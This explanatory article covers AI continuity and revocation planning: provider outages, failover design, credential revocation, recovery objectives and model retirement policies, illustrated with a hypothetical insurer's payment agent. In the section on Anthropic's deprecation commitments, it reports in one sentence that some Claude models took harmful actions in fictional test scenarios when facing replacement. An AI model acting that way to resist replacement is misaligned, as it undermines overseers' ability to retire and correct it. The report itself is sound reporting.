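# Continuity and revocation planning for AI dependencies: lost providers, withdrawn models and agents with too much authority

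## What an organisation depends on when it uses AI, and what a continuity plan contains

Continuity and revocation planning for AI prepares an organisation for losing an AI service that its business needs and for shutting out one that it no longer trusts. The continuity part comes from business continuity, an established discipline with its own standards, and the revocation part comes from computer security, where administrators have long had to cancel stolen passwords and close the accounts of people who leave. AI brings the two together because many organisations now rent a model from another company and also let software that runs on the model act inside their own systems.

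Interest in the subject grew after a US government order led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 model in June 2026. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint Security suggested that a company relying on one model might consider a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on hardware they control.

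### From a claim to a model

A customer of a hypothetical insurer reports a burst pipe and uploads photographs and a plumber's bill. A claims handler opens the case in the insurer's claims application, which sends the documents to a language model with instructions to summarise the damage and compare it with the policy. If the claim is small and the policy plainly covers it, an agent pays it. An agent is software in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, using credentials that someone has given it. This one can look up policies, write to the claims database and send payment instructions to the bank.

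Several layers lie between the handler and the model, and they may have different owners. The application sends its request to a gateway, which is software that passes model requests to one of several providers. A provider is the company that runs a model and sells access to it, directly or through a cloud reseller. An insurer that buys through a reseller may have no contract with the provider. The request also specifies a model version, and two versions with nearly the same name can handle the same claim differently.

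The chain depends on credentials. The insurer needs one key for the gateway and another for the cloud account, and the agent needs its own credentials for the database and the bank. Many of these come in pairs, with a short-lived access token that permits actions and a longer-lived refresh token that is used to get new access tokens.

Any layer can fail by itself. A second provider adds little protection if both providers sit behind the same gateway and that gateway fails. Bain & Company's *Resilience by Design* (2026) advises companies to map how concentrated their dependencies are across model providers, cloud infrastructure, data platforms and orchestration tools (the software that coordinates the others), and where those dependencies cluster geographically.

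### Four failures

If the provider's service goes down for an afternoon, the insurer only has to manage until the service returns. The usual remedy is failover, which means moving requests to a backup when the primary service fails.

Waiting does not help if a model has been withdrawn. Withdrawal means the model permanently stops being available, whether the provider scheduled this or was forced into it. The insurer then needs substitution, which means replacing one model or provider with another and showing that the replacement still does the work acceptably. Most of the effort goes into showing that it does.

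In a third case, an attacker has broken into the company that makes the gateway and may hold the insurer's keys. The claims desk notices nothing wrong because summaries arrive on time and payments go out, but the insurer remains exposed for as long as this normal service continues. The insurer needs revocation, which means ending a credential's or an agent's authority so that nobody can take further action with it.

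The last case can happen without an attacker. The insurer meant its agent to pay claims of up to £500, but the agent's bank credential permits payments of any amount to any account. The agent may work correctly for months before it misreads a bill and sends £50,000. Security engineers guard against this with least privilege, the rule that a user or agent should have only the permissions its task needs.

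### Keeping work going and cutting access

An organisation needs to keep claims moving during an outage or after a withdrawal. If a supplier is compromised or an agent has too much authority, it needs to stop something at once, even if claims pile up. A measure that serves one of these aims can undermine the other.

Suppose the insurer's gateway restarts the payment agent on a second provider whenever the first stops responding. If a security officer blocks the first provider because payments are going to the wrong recipients, the block will trigger the failover, and the agent will resume work with the same bank credential. Each spare provider also adds keys that someone could steal. But if the insurer's shutdown triggers too easily, every false alarm will cause an outage.

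NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recognises this tension in the online playbook to its AI risk framework. It advises organisations to follow standard protocols when they take an AI system out of operation, temporarily or permanently, so that disruption stays low, with backup systems where appropriate and thresholds set beforehand. This is sound advice, but it leaves open how much disruption to accept when money is leaving the account. Narrow credentials make that choice easier. If the bank token is separate from the database login, the insurer can stop payments and let the agent go on preparing files for a human to approve. With one credential for everything, the insurer would have to cut off all of the agent's access to stop the payments.

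### The guidance planners can draw on

Much of the relevant guidance predates today's dependence on AI. In *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010) set out a seven-step process for US agencies, which other organisations may also use: write a policy, analyse the impact of disruption, put preventive controls in place, choose recovery strategies, write the plan, test it and train people in it, and keep it up to date. They wrote for mainframes, client/server systems and telecommunications, and a large part of the guide concerns alternate buildings and replacement hardware. They note in a footnote that critical resources such as electric power may be outside the organisation's control, as the model normally is for a company that rents it.

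The international standard for business continuity, ISO 22301, applies to organisations of any type or size. According to ISO's *Security and resilience*, it covers organisations that need to keep delivering products and services "at an acceptable predefined capacity during a disruption". A third edition, now at the committee-draft stage, will replace the 2019 edition.

AI-specific provisions appear in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary risk management framework that NIST is now revising. Govern 6.2 calls for contingency processes to handle failures in third-party data or AI systems that an organisation deems high-risk. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. Read strictly, that wording does not cover the insurer's compromised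 gateway, where outputs look normal, or the agent that has not yet misused its excess authority. The framework's playbook covers most of this gap by adding risks that exceed the organisation's tolerance as a ground for deactivation.

### Inventory and impact analysis

A plan starts with a dependency inventory, a record of which business processes rely on which models, providers, resellers, gateways and credentials. In its Generative AI Profile of July 2024, a companion to the framework, NIST suggests that inventory entries include the underlying models, their versions and the modes of access. It does not suggest including credentials, so a planner has to add them. The profile also allows exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software. Such exemptions are risky for continuity because an embedded model can become unavailable as easily as any other, and the insurer may not know it was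 there.

For the claims desk, an inventory might begin like this:

| Layer | Entry | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Claims system with summary and payment functions | Insurer, software vendor |
| Gateway | Outside routing service | Gateway company |
| Reseller | Cloud account that buys model access | Cloud company |
| Provider and model | The exact version the claims desk tested | Provider, or a government |
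| Credentials | Gateway key, cloud key, database login, bank tokens | Insurer or the issuer of each |
| Agent | Payment agent, with the head of claims as owner | Insurer |

Keeping such a record takes considerable work. Jitterbit (2026), a seller of integration software, surveyed more than 1,500 IT decision-makers on three continents and reported an average of 28 deployed agents per business. The company has an interest in the market, but even a third as many agents, with several credentials each, would be too many to track from memory.

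Impact analysis then identifies the consequences of losing each entry. Swanson and colleagues divide it into three steps: find the processes a system supports and the harm if they stop, list the resources needed to restart them, and rank what to recover first. In their example, which uses notional times, invoice processing can be down for 72 hours but report preparation for only 30, because late reports would draw press attention. The insurer might likewise find that paying a family without a habitable home is more urgent than producing its weekly fraud summary.

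### Recovery objectives

A recovery time objective is the longest a process may be down before the harm is unacceptable. Swanson and colleagues split this idea into two numbers. The maximum tolerable downtime belongs to the business process, and the recovery time objective, in their narrower sense, belongs to the system underneath it. The system's number normally has to be smaller, because work piles up during an outage and somebody has to process it afterwards:

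recovery time objective + time to clear the backlog ≤ maximum tolerable downtime

If the insurer can tolerate 24 hours without urgent payments, and clearing a day's backlog takes six hours, the model or its replacement must be running within 18 hours. Shorter recovery times cost more. Swanson and colleagues advise comparing the cost of disruption, which rises the longer it lasts, with the cost of faster recovery, and choosing the recovery time at which the two are equal.

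A recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent data, measured in time, that an organisation accepts losing. With nightly backups, a database that fails at three in the afternoon loses everything since the night before. This objective matters little for an outage at the model provider, which doesn't affect the insurer's records, but it matters a great deal for an agent that can write to the database. If the insurer restores last night's copy, it loses the record of this morning's payments, and an agent working from the restored records could pay the same claims again. The recovery procedure therefore needs to include the bank's own list of transactions.

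### Degraded mode and the people who decide

Degraded mode is a planned way of working with less capability, or by hand, until normal service returns. NIST's profile notes that fallback may include manual processing, but Swanson and colleagues consider manual work typically acceptable only for short disruptions. This is because working by hand reduces capacity. If a handler settles 60 claims a day with the model and 15 without it, the desk falls to a quarter of its capacity. ISO's word "predefined" means deciding in advance which quarter of the claims to handle. Somebody also has to keep the skill of reading a claim without the model.

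Swanson and colleagues call for one senior role, such as chief information officer, to hold overall authority, including the authority to activate the plan, and for team leaders to have designated alternates. This suits a decision to move to a backup provider, which can usually wait for a telephone call. But an agent that is misdirecting payments at three in the morning may need to be stopped before a senior official can be reached. The profile recommends writing criteria for deactivation and escalating any case that meets them to the organisation's risk management authority. An insurer could go further and authorise the duty engineer to freeze payments before escalating, leaving the decision to restart them with someone senior. Joanna Chen, chief information security officer at the software company Dashlane, told IT Brew that "no AI agent is going to be held accountable", so the organisation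 must know which person will be held accountable.

### Substitution, revocation and testing

To replace a model, the insurer needs a candidate and a way to judge it, usually a regression test set, which is a fixed collection of tasks for checking whether the replacement does the work as well as the old model. A few hundred closed claims with known correct outcomes would serve. If the candidate is an open-weight model, no provider can switch off a copy that the insurer already holds, but the insurer has to supply the hardware and staff. A rented backup may lack capacity when the insurer needs it. Swanson and colleagues noticed this problem in shared recovery sites, where several customers may contract for the same site and it may not hold them all if disaster strikes them together. Similarly, when a large AI provider fails, its customers may well turn to the same few alternatives. The 2010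 advice to negotiate priority in the contract applies here too.

The profile recommends reviewing contracts to avoid arbitrary termination of critical services. EU law requires some firms to have an exit plan, which is a documented and tested way to leave a supplier without interrupting an important service.

Revocation needs its own written steps, because the obvious action is often incomplete. The insurer needs to cancel both the agent's access token and its refresh token. Anyone holding the refresh token can obtain a new access token, and the current access token may work until it expires even if the refresh token has been cancelled. Payment instructions already queued at the bank will go through unless someone stops them there. The playbook also includes preserving material for forensic and legal review and setting criteria for putting a system back into use, which people in a hurry forget.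 The insurer should therefore disable the agent and copy its logs before anyone deletes it.

Swanson and colleagues recommend more demanding tests for more important systems. For systems of low importance, they recommend a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a scenario. For moderate ones they recommend a functional exercise that includes recovery from backup, and for the most important a full-scale exercise with an actual failover. By that scale, a tabletop exercise is not enough for an agent that pays out money. The insurer would have to switch models on real work, revoke the agent's credentials and confirm that a test payment fails. Swanson and colleagues also call for a review of the plan whenever any element changes significantly, and for AI every new model version is a reason to review it.

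### How prepared organisations are

Most of the figures in circulation come from companies with something to sell. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) is a broadly useful survey report from Zapier, whose software connects applications and AI models. Zapier promotes that software throughout the report as the cure for dependence on one vendor. The survey firm Centiment questioned 542 US executives and decision-makers between 30 January and 6 February 2026, all at organisations that pay for AI. The stated margin of error is about four percentage points.

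When asked what would happen if their main AI vendor's services ended tomorrow, 6% of respondents said they could stop using them without interruption, and 20% expected to lose efficiency but keep core functions. Another 47% said at least one key function would stop working correctly, and 27% said they relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. The last two groups add up to the headline figure of 74%, which Bain & Company repeat as the share expecting disruption. Adding them is reasonable, but the total combines a prediction about failure with a statement about reliance.

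The survey's migration results are more informative because they draw on experience. Of the respondents, 89% believed they could switch vendors within four weeks, and 13% within a day. Two-thirds had tried to migrate, and 58% of those, or about 38% of the whole sample, said the attempt either failed or took significantly more effort than expected. Flanigan treats the contrast as proof of overconfidence. It may be, but both results can be true, because a migration can be difficult and still finish within a month. Continuity planners most need to know how many attempts failed outright, but the published figures combine these with difficult successes.

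Forty-four percent used several AI vendors at once to spread the risk, and 42% had contingency plans for price changes, contract changes or outages. The report gives no figure for how many had tested their plans.

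## Service outages and failover tests: OpenAI in June 2025 and later failures

Several large outages in 2025 and 2026 tested such plans and the providers' own recovery systems. In many of these outages, an automatic safeguard failed along with the service it protected or made the damage worse. A customer's failover system can go wrong in the same ways.

### OpenAI, June 2025

At 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025, a daily operating system update on the GPU servers that run OpenAI's models restarted the software that manages the servers' network connections. According to OpenAI's post-incident report, the restart conflicted with another networking program, and the affected servers lost all their network routes. Without routes, they could not receive requests or return answers. Outside measurements by ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, fit this account.

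Alerts went off immediately, but errors stayed low for two hours. At 1:45 a.m. Pacific time, while OpenAI was rebalancing the remaining capacity, the error rate was still about 5%. It then peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. The worst period ran from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m., which was 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. in London, most of a claims desk's working day. The API recovered fully at 12:30 p.m. and the remaining services at 3 p.m., more than fifteen hours after the outage began.

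Recovery was slow because engineers had to re-image the servers (reinstall their system software). OpenAI had no "break-glass" tools for restoring the network connections quickly in an emergency. It has since turned off automatic daily updates on these machines.

At the peak of the outage, about three in four API requests still succeeded. A backup that takes over only when the provider stops responding completely might not have activated at all that day.

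### AWS, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a failure of similar length on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), three independent copies of a program keep the addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. One copy checked that its list of addresses was the latest, but it was running unusually slowly, and by the time it wrote the list, it overwrote a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list as obsolete, which left DynamoDB with no address in the Northern Virginia region, and the automation could not repair the empty record.

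Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but dealing with the consequences took another twelve. A system that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB and had lost contact with many of those servers. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, which kept the system from making progress. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this state. Engineers tried several fixes before they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

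The backlog then delayed network settings for new servers. Health checks failed on working servers that were not yet reachable, and automatic failover took usable capacity out of service. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off the automatic failover.

Organisations with copies of their data in other regions could keep using them. But some customers could not sign in to the AWS console for those regions either, because sign-in depended on Northern Virginia, so their staff could not use the console to start a spare system there.

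### OpenAI and Azure, July 2026

The best-documented large AI outage of 2026 started with a cloud fault. OpenAI (2026) reported errors in ChatGPT, the API and its coding agent Codex from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July, and blamed network maintenance at an unnamed infrastructure provider. The provider was almost certainly Microsoft Azure. According to Petri's *Microsoft*, a trade-press report, an outage in Azure's West US region began in the same minute and had the same kind of cause. Azure finished undoing the change at 11:26 a.m., according to the timeline in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026), and OpenAI gives the same time for the return of its regional connection.

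Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes Microsoft's final review of the outage. Microsoft had set out to repair one optical network device, but a software defect widened the repair to every optical device carrying traffic out of a datacentre. A safety check was meant to keep at least one of two redundant paths open, but it assessed each device separately and so approved the removal of all of them. An automatic rollback system detected the failure and repeatedly tried to reverse it, but it needed the connection that the maintenance had cut.

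OpenAI began to recover at 11:16 a.m. Then the infrastructure provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic activated in more regions and dropped OpenAI's requests, causing a second wave of errors.

Barua, who founded the monitoring company IncidentHub, counted 19 other online services that acknowledged problems caused by the Azure fault. Sixteen still had open incidents after Azure declared that it had recovered, and some took more than three hours to post a notice. If the insurer's claims application had run on one of these services, the desk could have stopped even with a working model and no contract with Azure. The insurer's staff would have had to detect the problem through their own monitoring.

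### How failover works, step by step

Failover begins with a health check. The insurer's gateway can send the provider a small test request every minute or watch the results of real requests, but either check has to cover the path that the work uses. On 18 November 2025, a networking supplier's faulty configuration made OpenAI's websites unreachable for many users for about three hours, while OpenAI reported that its API stayed healthy. A gateway that checked the website would have moved claims away from a working model. On 21 July 2026, new logins failed while OpenAI's models kept responding, so a check on the model would have missed staff who could not sign in.

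One of the sites that became unreachable in the November failure was the developer platform, where customers manage their API keys. A customer who discovered a stolen key that morning might have been unable to revoke it there, and the key would have kept working.

Error codes can also mislead. Web services conventionally use codes in the 500s for their own faults and codes in the 400s for faults in the request, so a simple failover rule counts only the 500s. In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model failed in seven Azure regions for about twenty hours, after an update that did not match the software running it. Customers received code 400, "bad request". According to Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026), the company's own monitoring treated such codes as customers' mistakes, which delayed detection. On 2 June 2026 a broken component at OpenAI rejected Codex requests with code 429, "too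 many requests", from users who had not exceeded their limits. A safer rule compares the current share of failed requests, whatever their code, with the usual share.

A badly designed check can also do harm. On 29 September 2026, a routine deployment in Azure's Sweden Central region sent about twenty times the normal traffic to a service that Azure's OpenAI models depend on. Each copy of that service counted as healthy only if it could connect to a database. The database was working, but the surge had used up the available connections, so copies failed the check and restarted automatically. This left fewer copies to carry the load, and more of them failed. Microsoft ended the outage after nearly six hours by removing the database connection from the check. The insurer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale: if its own internet connection drops, every provider will appear to be down,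 and switching between them won't help.

The second step is the timeout, the longest the application will wait before it treats a request as failed. A single limit is hard to set because a model may properly take a minute to finish a long answer. A short limit for the first words and a longer one for the whole answer work better. During the June 2026 incident, answers took longer than normal to start, which a limit on the first words would catch early. Retries add to the wait, so three attempts of 60 seconds each keep a claims handler waiting three minutes before the backup gets the request.

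When an agent's request times out, it is also unclear whether the action went through. If the payment agent loses its connection after sending an instruction, the bank may already have received it. Each payment therefore needs a unique reference so that the bank can recognise and ignore a repeat.

Applications usually retry a failed request after one second, then two, then four, with some random variation so that thousands of customers do not all return at the same moment. Suppose a quarter of requests fail at random, matching the API's peak failure rate in June 2025. Two retries would cut the share of failed tasks from 25% to about 1.6%, but they would also raise the number of requests by 31% (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.31). If the provider is short of capacity, the extra requests cause more failures. Retries at different layers multiply, so if the application, the gateway and the provider's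 software library each make three attempts, one claim can produce 27 requests.

On 29 May 2026 the Azure OpenAI service was recovering from a fault when it failed again. Microsoft traced the second failure to retries from one of its internal services, which had no adequate limit on how many requests it could send. A month earlier, according to OpenAI, retries had helped turn a brief disturbance in its login systems into an outage of more than 90 minutes.

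A circuit breaker limits this damage. This software counts recent failures and, above a set threshold, stops sending requests to the failing provider. After a pause it lets a few through. If they succeed, normal traffic resumes; otherwise the pause starts again. With a 10% threshold, a breaker would probably have kept sending requests during the early hours of the June 2025 outage and stopped as it worsened, whereas with a 50% threshold it might never have stopped. A very low threshold would send work to the backup after every brief disturbance.

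Once the breaker opens, the gateway needs an ordered fallback list. The insurer might list the same model in another region first, then a different model from the same provider, then another provider, and finally degraded mode, with handlers reading the claims themselves. Each step changes more about how the work is done, and every model listed must already have passed a quality test. The right order depends on what has failed. The March 2026 fault in Azure did not affect any other GPT model, so switching to a different model from the same provider would have helped. Listing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as backups for each other would have helped little later that month, when a network problem at Anthropic raised error rates for both, according to the company's postmortem as reproduced by Pingoru (2026).

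Someone must also be able to make the switch by hand. When OpenAI lost a database copy in one region on 19 July 2026, its automatic failover moved too little traffic away. Engineers began redirecting traffic manually after 38 minutes, and full service returned 19 minutes later.

The last step, returning to the primary, should be gradual. AWS took almost two and a half hours to lift its limits on new requests. At the end of September 2026, Azure network gateways that had restarted during an update were counted as healthy before they had recovered their settings. The update then moved on to their redundant partners, and some customers lost both gateways. The insurer could send 5% of claims back to the primary, then a quarter, then the rest, requiring a period of normal error rates at each stage. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026)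 counted four incidents in the four days to 25 July, when an application that returned immediately after each recovery could have switched back and forth repeatedly.

### Why backups fail together

On paper, a second provider is extremely effective. Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the share of time when both are down is:

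0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or 0.0025%

That is about 13 minutes a year. Now suppose that 10% of each provider's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as a common cloud region. The other 90% still overlaps only by chance, but the shared part takes down both:

(0.9 × 0.005)² + 0.1 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00052, or 0.052%

The result is roughly four and a half hours of downtime a year, about twenty times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, the shared cause. Adding a third provider exposed to the same cause would therefore reduce downtime by only about 11 minutes a year, while moving one provider to a different cloud could reduce it by hours.

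The chance that the backup is down when the primary has already failed is 0.5% if the providers fail independently, and just over 10% if they share a tenth of their failures. The failover mechanism can also fail. If it does so in one outage out of five, the insurer loses almost nine hours a year even with a backup that never goes down.

A shared cloud is the most obvious common cause of failure. Two AI providers may both rent capacity in the region that fails, or one provider may share that region with the insurer's own application. Physical separation within a region helps less than it appears to. Azure divides many regions into three availability zones, which are groups of datacentres meant to fail separately. When a thunderstorm cut the power to its West US 2 region in May 2026, generators took over in all three zones, but cooling equipment then locked itself out in more than one of them.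 At least one datacentre in every zone lost service.

A shared gateway is a single point of failure, and an attacker who breaches it may also get the keys to every provider behind it. A direct connection to one provider, with a separate key and no dependence on the gateway's login system, removes that single point of failure.

Displaced users can also overload a backup that was healthy when the primary failed. This happened inside Azure in March 2026, while engineers were undoing the faulty GPT-5.2 update. The routing system had incomplete information about capacity and sent too much traffic to a few regions. Customers there received "too many requests" errors although other regions had room.

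The same thing could happen between companies. Suppose one provider handles 60% of requests and two others handle 20% each. If half of the first provider's traffic suddenly moves to the other two in equal shares, each must handle 75% more requests. They may put customers with reserved capacity first and turn newcomers away. An unused backup account with a low limit on requests per minute would then be almost useless. The insurer can reduce the risk by paying for enough reserved capacity to cover urgent claims and by sending the backup a small share of ordinary work every day, which also shows whether the keys are still valid.

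### Testing recovery before an outage

The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise. The insurer's staff could talk through the events of 23 July 2026 hour by hour, as errors start, the cloud company's status page shows nothing, and service returns and then fails again. They would have to decide who orders the switch and which claims come first. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with government agencies and companies in 2024, and drew on them for a playbook it published in January 2025. Those exercises covered attacks and how to share information about them. A discussion can reveal a missing telephone number or an unclear line of authority, but not how long a switch takes.

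For that, engineers inject faults into a test copy of the system. Recent outages supply a good list of faults to inject:

- a quarter of requests fail and the rest succeed
- valid requests come back with code 400 or 429
- the first words of an answer arrive a minute late
- a supporting service returns a wrong answer instead of none

The last case happened to AWS in October 2025. Its support centre moved to another region as planned. AWS had designed the centre to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding, but the system returned invalid data instead, and customers could not open support cases for almost three hours.

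In the next stage, the insurer first moves a small share of live claims to the backup and compares the results. Then, on a working day with extra handlers on duty, it blocks the network path to the primary for two hours. A named person watches the test and can end it. The payment agent should keep its normal limits, or lower ones, because the test could cause a real incident, such as paying a claim twice.

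| What to measure | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Engineers block the primary | The first alert reaches a person |
| Time to switch | The first alert | The backup completes a claim correctly |
| Task quality | The first claim on the backup | Handlers have checked a sample against the primary's usual standard |
| Backlog | Engineers unblock the primary | The queue is back to its normal length |
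| Return | Engineers unblock the primary | All traffic is back, with normal errors and no duplicate payments |

Measuring detection, decision and rollback separately shows which stage takes longest. In the GPT-5.2 failure, Microsoft Azure took 59 minutes to detect the problem and another three hours to decide to return to the earlier configuration. Engineers had started work on a new fix during those three hours. The rollback then took almost fifteen hours. Faster alerts would have saved an hour at most, so an insurer with similar results would do better to decide in advance when to switch and to find out why switching is slow.

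The test also has to include the switching equipment. In February 2026 an Azure datacentre in West US lost mains power and its generators started as designed, but a control-system fault prevented them from taking over the load. The batteries ran out after a few minutes. A test that only started the generators would have missed this fault. The insurer would make the same mistake if it sent the backup model a few sample claims but never made the gateway switch to it. Staff should also try to reach the gateway's controls, their runbook and each other while the primary's cloud is blocked, since Azure's rollback system failed in July because it had no connection.

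The result of one successful exercise does not stay valid for long. OpenAI said after the June 2025 outage that it was planning regular disaster recovery drills. After the failure of 19 July 2026, it was still promising to verify that its services could survive the loss of a single database copy, and after the outage of 23 July it promised wider tests of regional failures. It may have held many drills in between, but its systems and the load on them had also changed. The insurer should repeat the live cut-off after any major change to its models, gateway or cloud, and at least once a year otherwise. Many financial firms in the EU have a legal duty to test continuity regularly.

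## Scheduled retirement: replacing one model with another

Most withdrawals are planned. A provider first deprecates a model, which means announcing its retirement while still running it, and later shuts it down. After that, every request to the model fails, however often the gateway retries it. The customer has only the notice period to find a replacement and show that it works.

### OpenAI's retirements since 2023

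On 20 March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Codex models three days later. These early models for writing code had been in free testing for more than a year. OpenAI has since reused the name for its coding agent. The software developer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the decision "a major strategic misstep" because such short notice shook developers' confidence in OpenAI just as competition was growing.

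OpenAI later published notice periods for its API, but they did not cover ChatGPT users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from consumer accounts with no deprecation period, as Willison (2025) described in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 model. Many users complained, some because they relied on GPT-4o for creative work. A day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

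On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Business customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. OpenAI then moved these to newer models automatically, so a company that had built one to help with claims, for example, did not choose the replacement.

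GPT-4o lasted longer in the API. OpenAI gave six months' notice for the oldest version, which it scheduled to end on 23 October 2026. The other two text versions will end on 14 January 2027, together with GPT-4.1. OpenAI announced this on 14 October, only three months ahead, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI cites neither in its list of deprecations. A post in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum objects to a shutdown "without required notice".

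### Notice periods compared

The main providers have different policies on how much warning they give before retiring a model and how they handle requests sent afterwards. The table draws on OpenAI's and Microsoft's published policies, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and, for Google, the company's release notes and the summary in *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026).

| Provider | Notice | Date known at release | Requests after retirement |
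|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants; previews may get 2 weeks | None | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | A "not sooner than" date | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | At least 2 weeks for previews | An "earliest" date for finished models | Fail, or go to a successor |
| Microsoft Azure | Reminder at least 60 days before, or 30 for previews | A fixed date, 18 months ahead for most models | Fail, or go to a successor |

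Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice, and every retirement date it announced in 2026 gave customers between 60 and 62 days. The "not sooner than" date, usually a year after release, gives earlier warning. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on 15 October 2026 and is still active, so a retirement notice could come at any time. Neither date helps if a government orders a model's withdrawal, as happened to Fable 5 in June 2026.

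Google has begun to redirect requests for deprecated models to newer ones instead of rejecting them. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it on 8 October, by which time it was already sending the model's traffic to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 18 September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models "are not deprecated". Six weeks later it deprecated two of them, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, and from 1 December it sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash at the newer model's prices. Redirection keeps the claims desk running, but on a model that the insurer may never have tested, and without the alert that an outright failure would have set off.

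Retirement dates also depend on how a customer accesses the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026), published on 7 May, set a 1 June end date for users of the company's Copilot coding tools. Microsoft listed 14 October for Azure, and the model will stay available through OpenAI's own API until January. If an inventory entry names only "GPT-4.1", the insurer therefore can't work out from it when its access ends.

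A backup model can become unavailable before its retirement date. Databricks, a data company that resells models, gives 30 or 90 days' notice of a retirement, but during that time only customers who used the model in the 30 days before the announcement keep access. Google Cloud blocks new access a month before retirement. An insurer that keeps an old model as a backup but never uses it may find it closed when it needs it, which is another reason to send the backup a little work every day.

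Published shutdown dates can also be wrong. In a Google developer forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, users reported that the model had begun to return "not found" errors before its listed date. One described "a massive production outage". The model then started working again.

### What Anthropic's promise to keep old models gives customers

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the parameters that make up a model) of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement about its development and use, record any preferences the model expresses, and keep the record with the weights, but it has not promised to act on those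 preferences.

Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers want to study old models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic still retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number.

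Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights means it could bring a retired model back, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to doing so or give customers a copy to run. If an insurer's claims process stops on the retirement date, the stored weights won't help unless Anthropic also provides the computers to run them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the policy in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* but wrote that much remained to be done to preserve practical access.

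Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and to API customers who ask for it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company is not committing to do the same for every model. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. A customer who needs either arrangement should get it in a contract before the model's shutdown date.

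### How customers meet the deadline

Many developers replace a retired model only after its shutdown date. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, and matched 5,139 of them to official announcements. Two people checked a sample of 300, and Kim used their judgements to correct the totals. For models that have now been shut down, an estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date.

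The paper's abstract overstates the problem by describing these late applications as already failing. Among the late changes that were actual migrations, the checkers classed 40% as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault. Some applications were probably idle. The sample is also open-source code, which includes many hobby projects, so an insurer with a change calendar should do better.

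Longer notice seems to help. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between the length of notice and the share of projects that moved late was moderate (−0.53), just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, 14% of projects moved late, compared with 97% when Anthropic gave 62 days for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the Assistants API required a rewrite, which may have forced people to plan, and 97% of projects were also late for an OpenAI preview model with six months' notice.

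In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name into it. A few projects already sent requests through a gateway or similar layer. Their changes were fairly small, but 70% of those changes still came late, about the same share as in other projects. Software can make the switch easier, but someone still has to know the date, so the dependency inventory should record each model's retirement date and the person responsible for replacing it. OpenAI and Microsoft help by publishing dates in a form that a program can check daily, and Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and key. Email notices are less reliable. Kim found developers who learned of a retirement from an error message, and notes that a notice may go to a contractor who created the account.

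About 8% of the genuine migrations involved a silent failure, in which the program caught the error and carried on. One application for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

### Pinned versions and moving aliases

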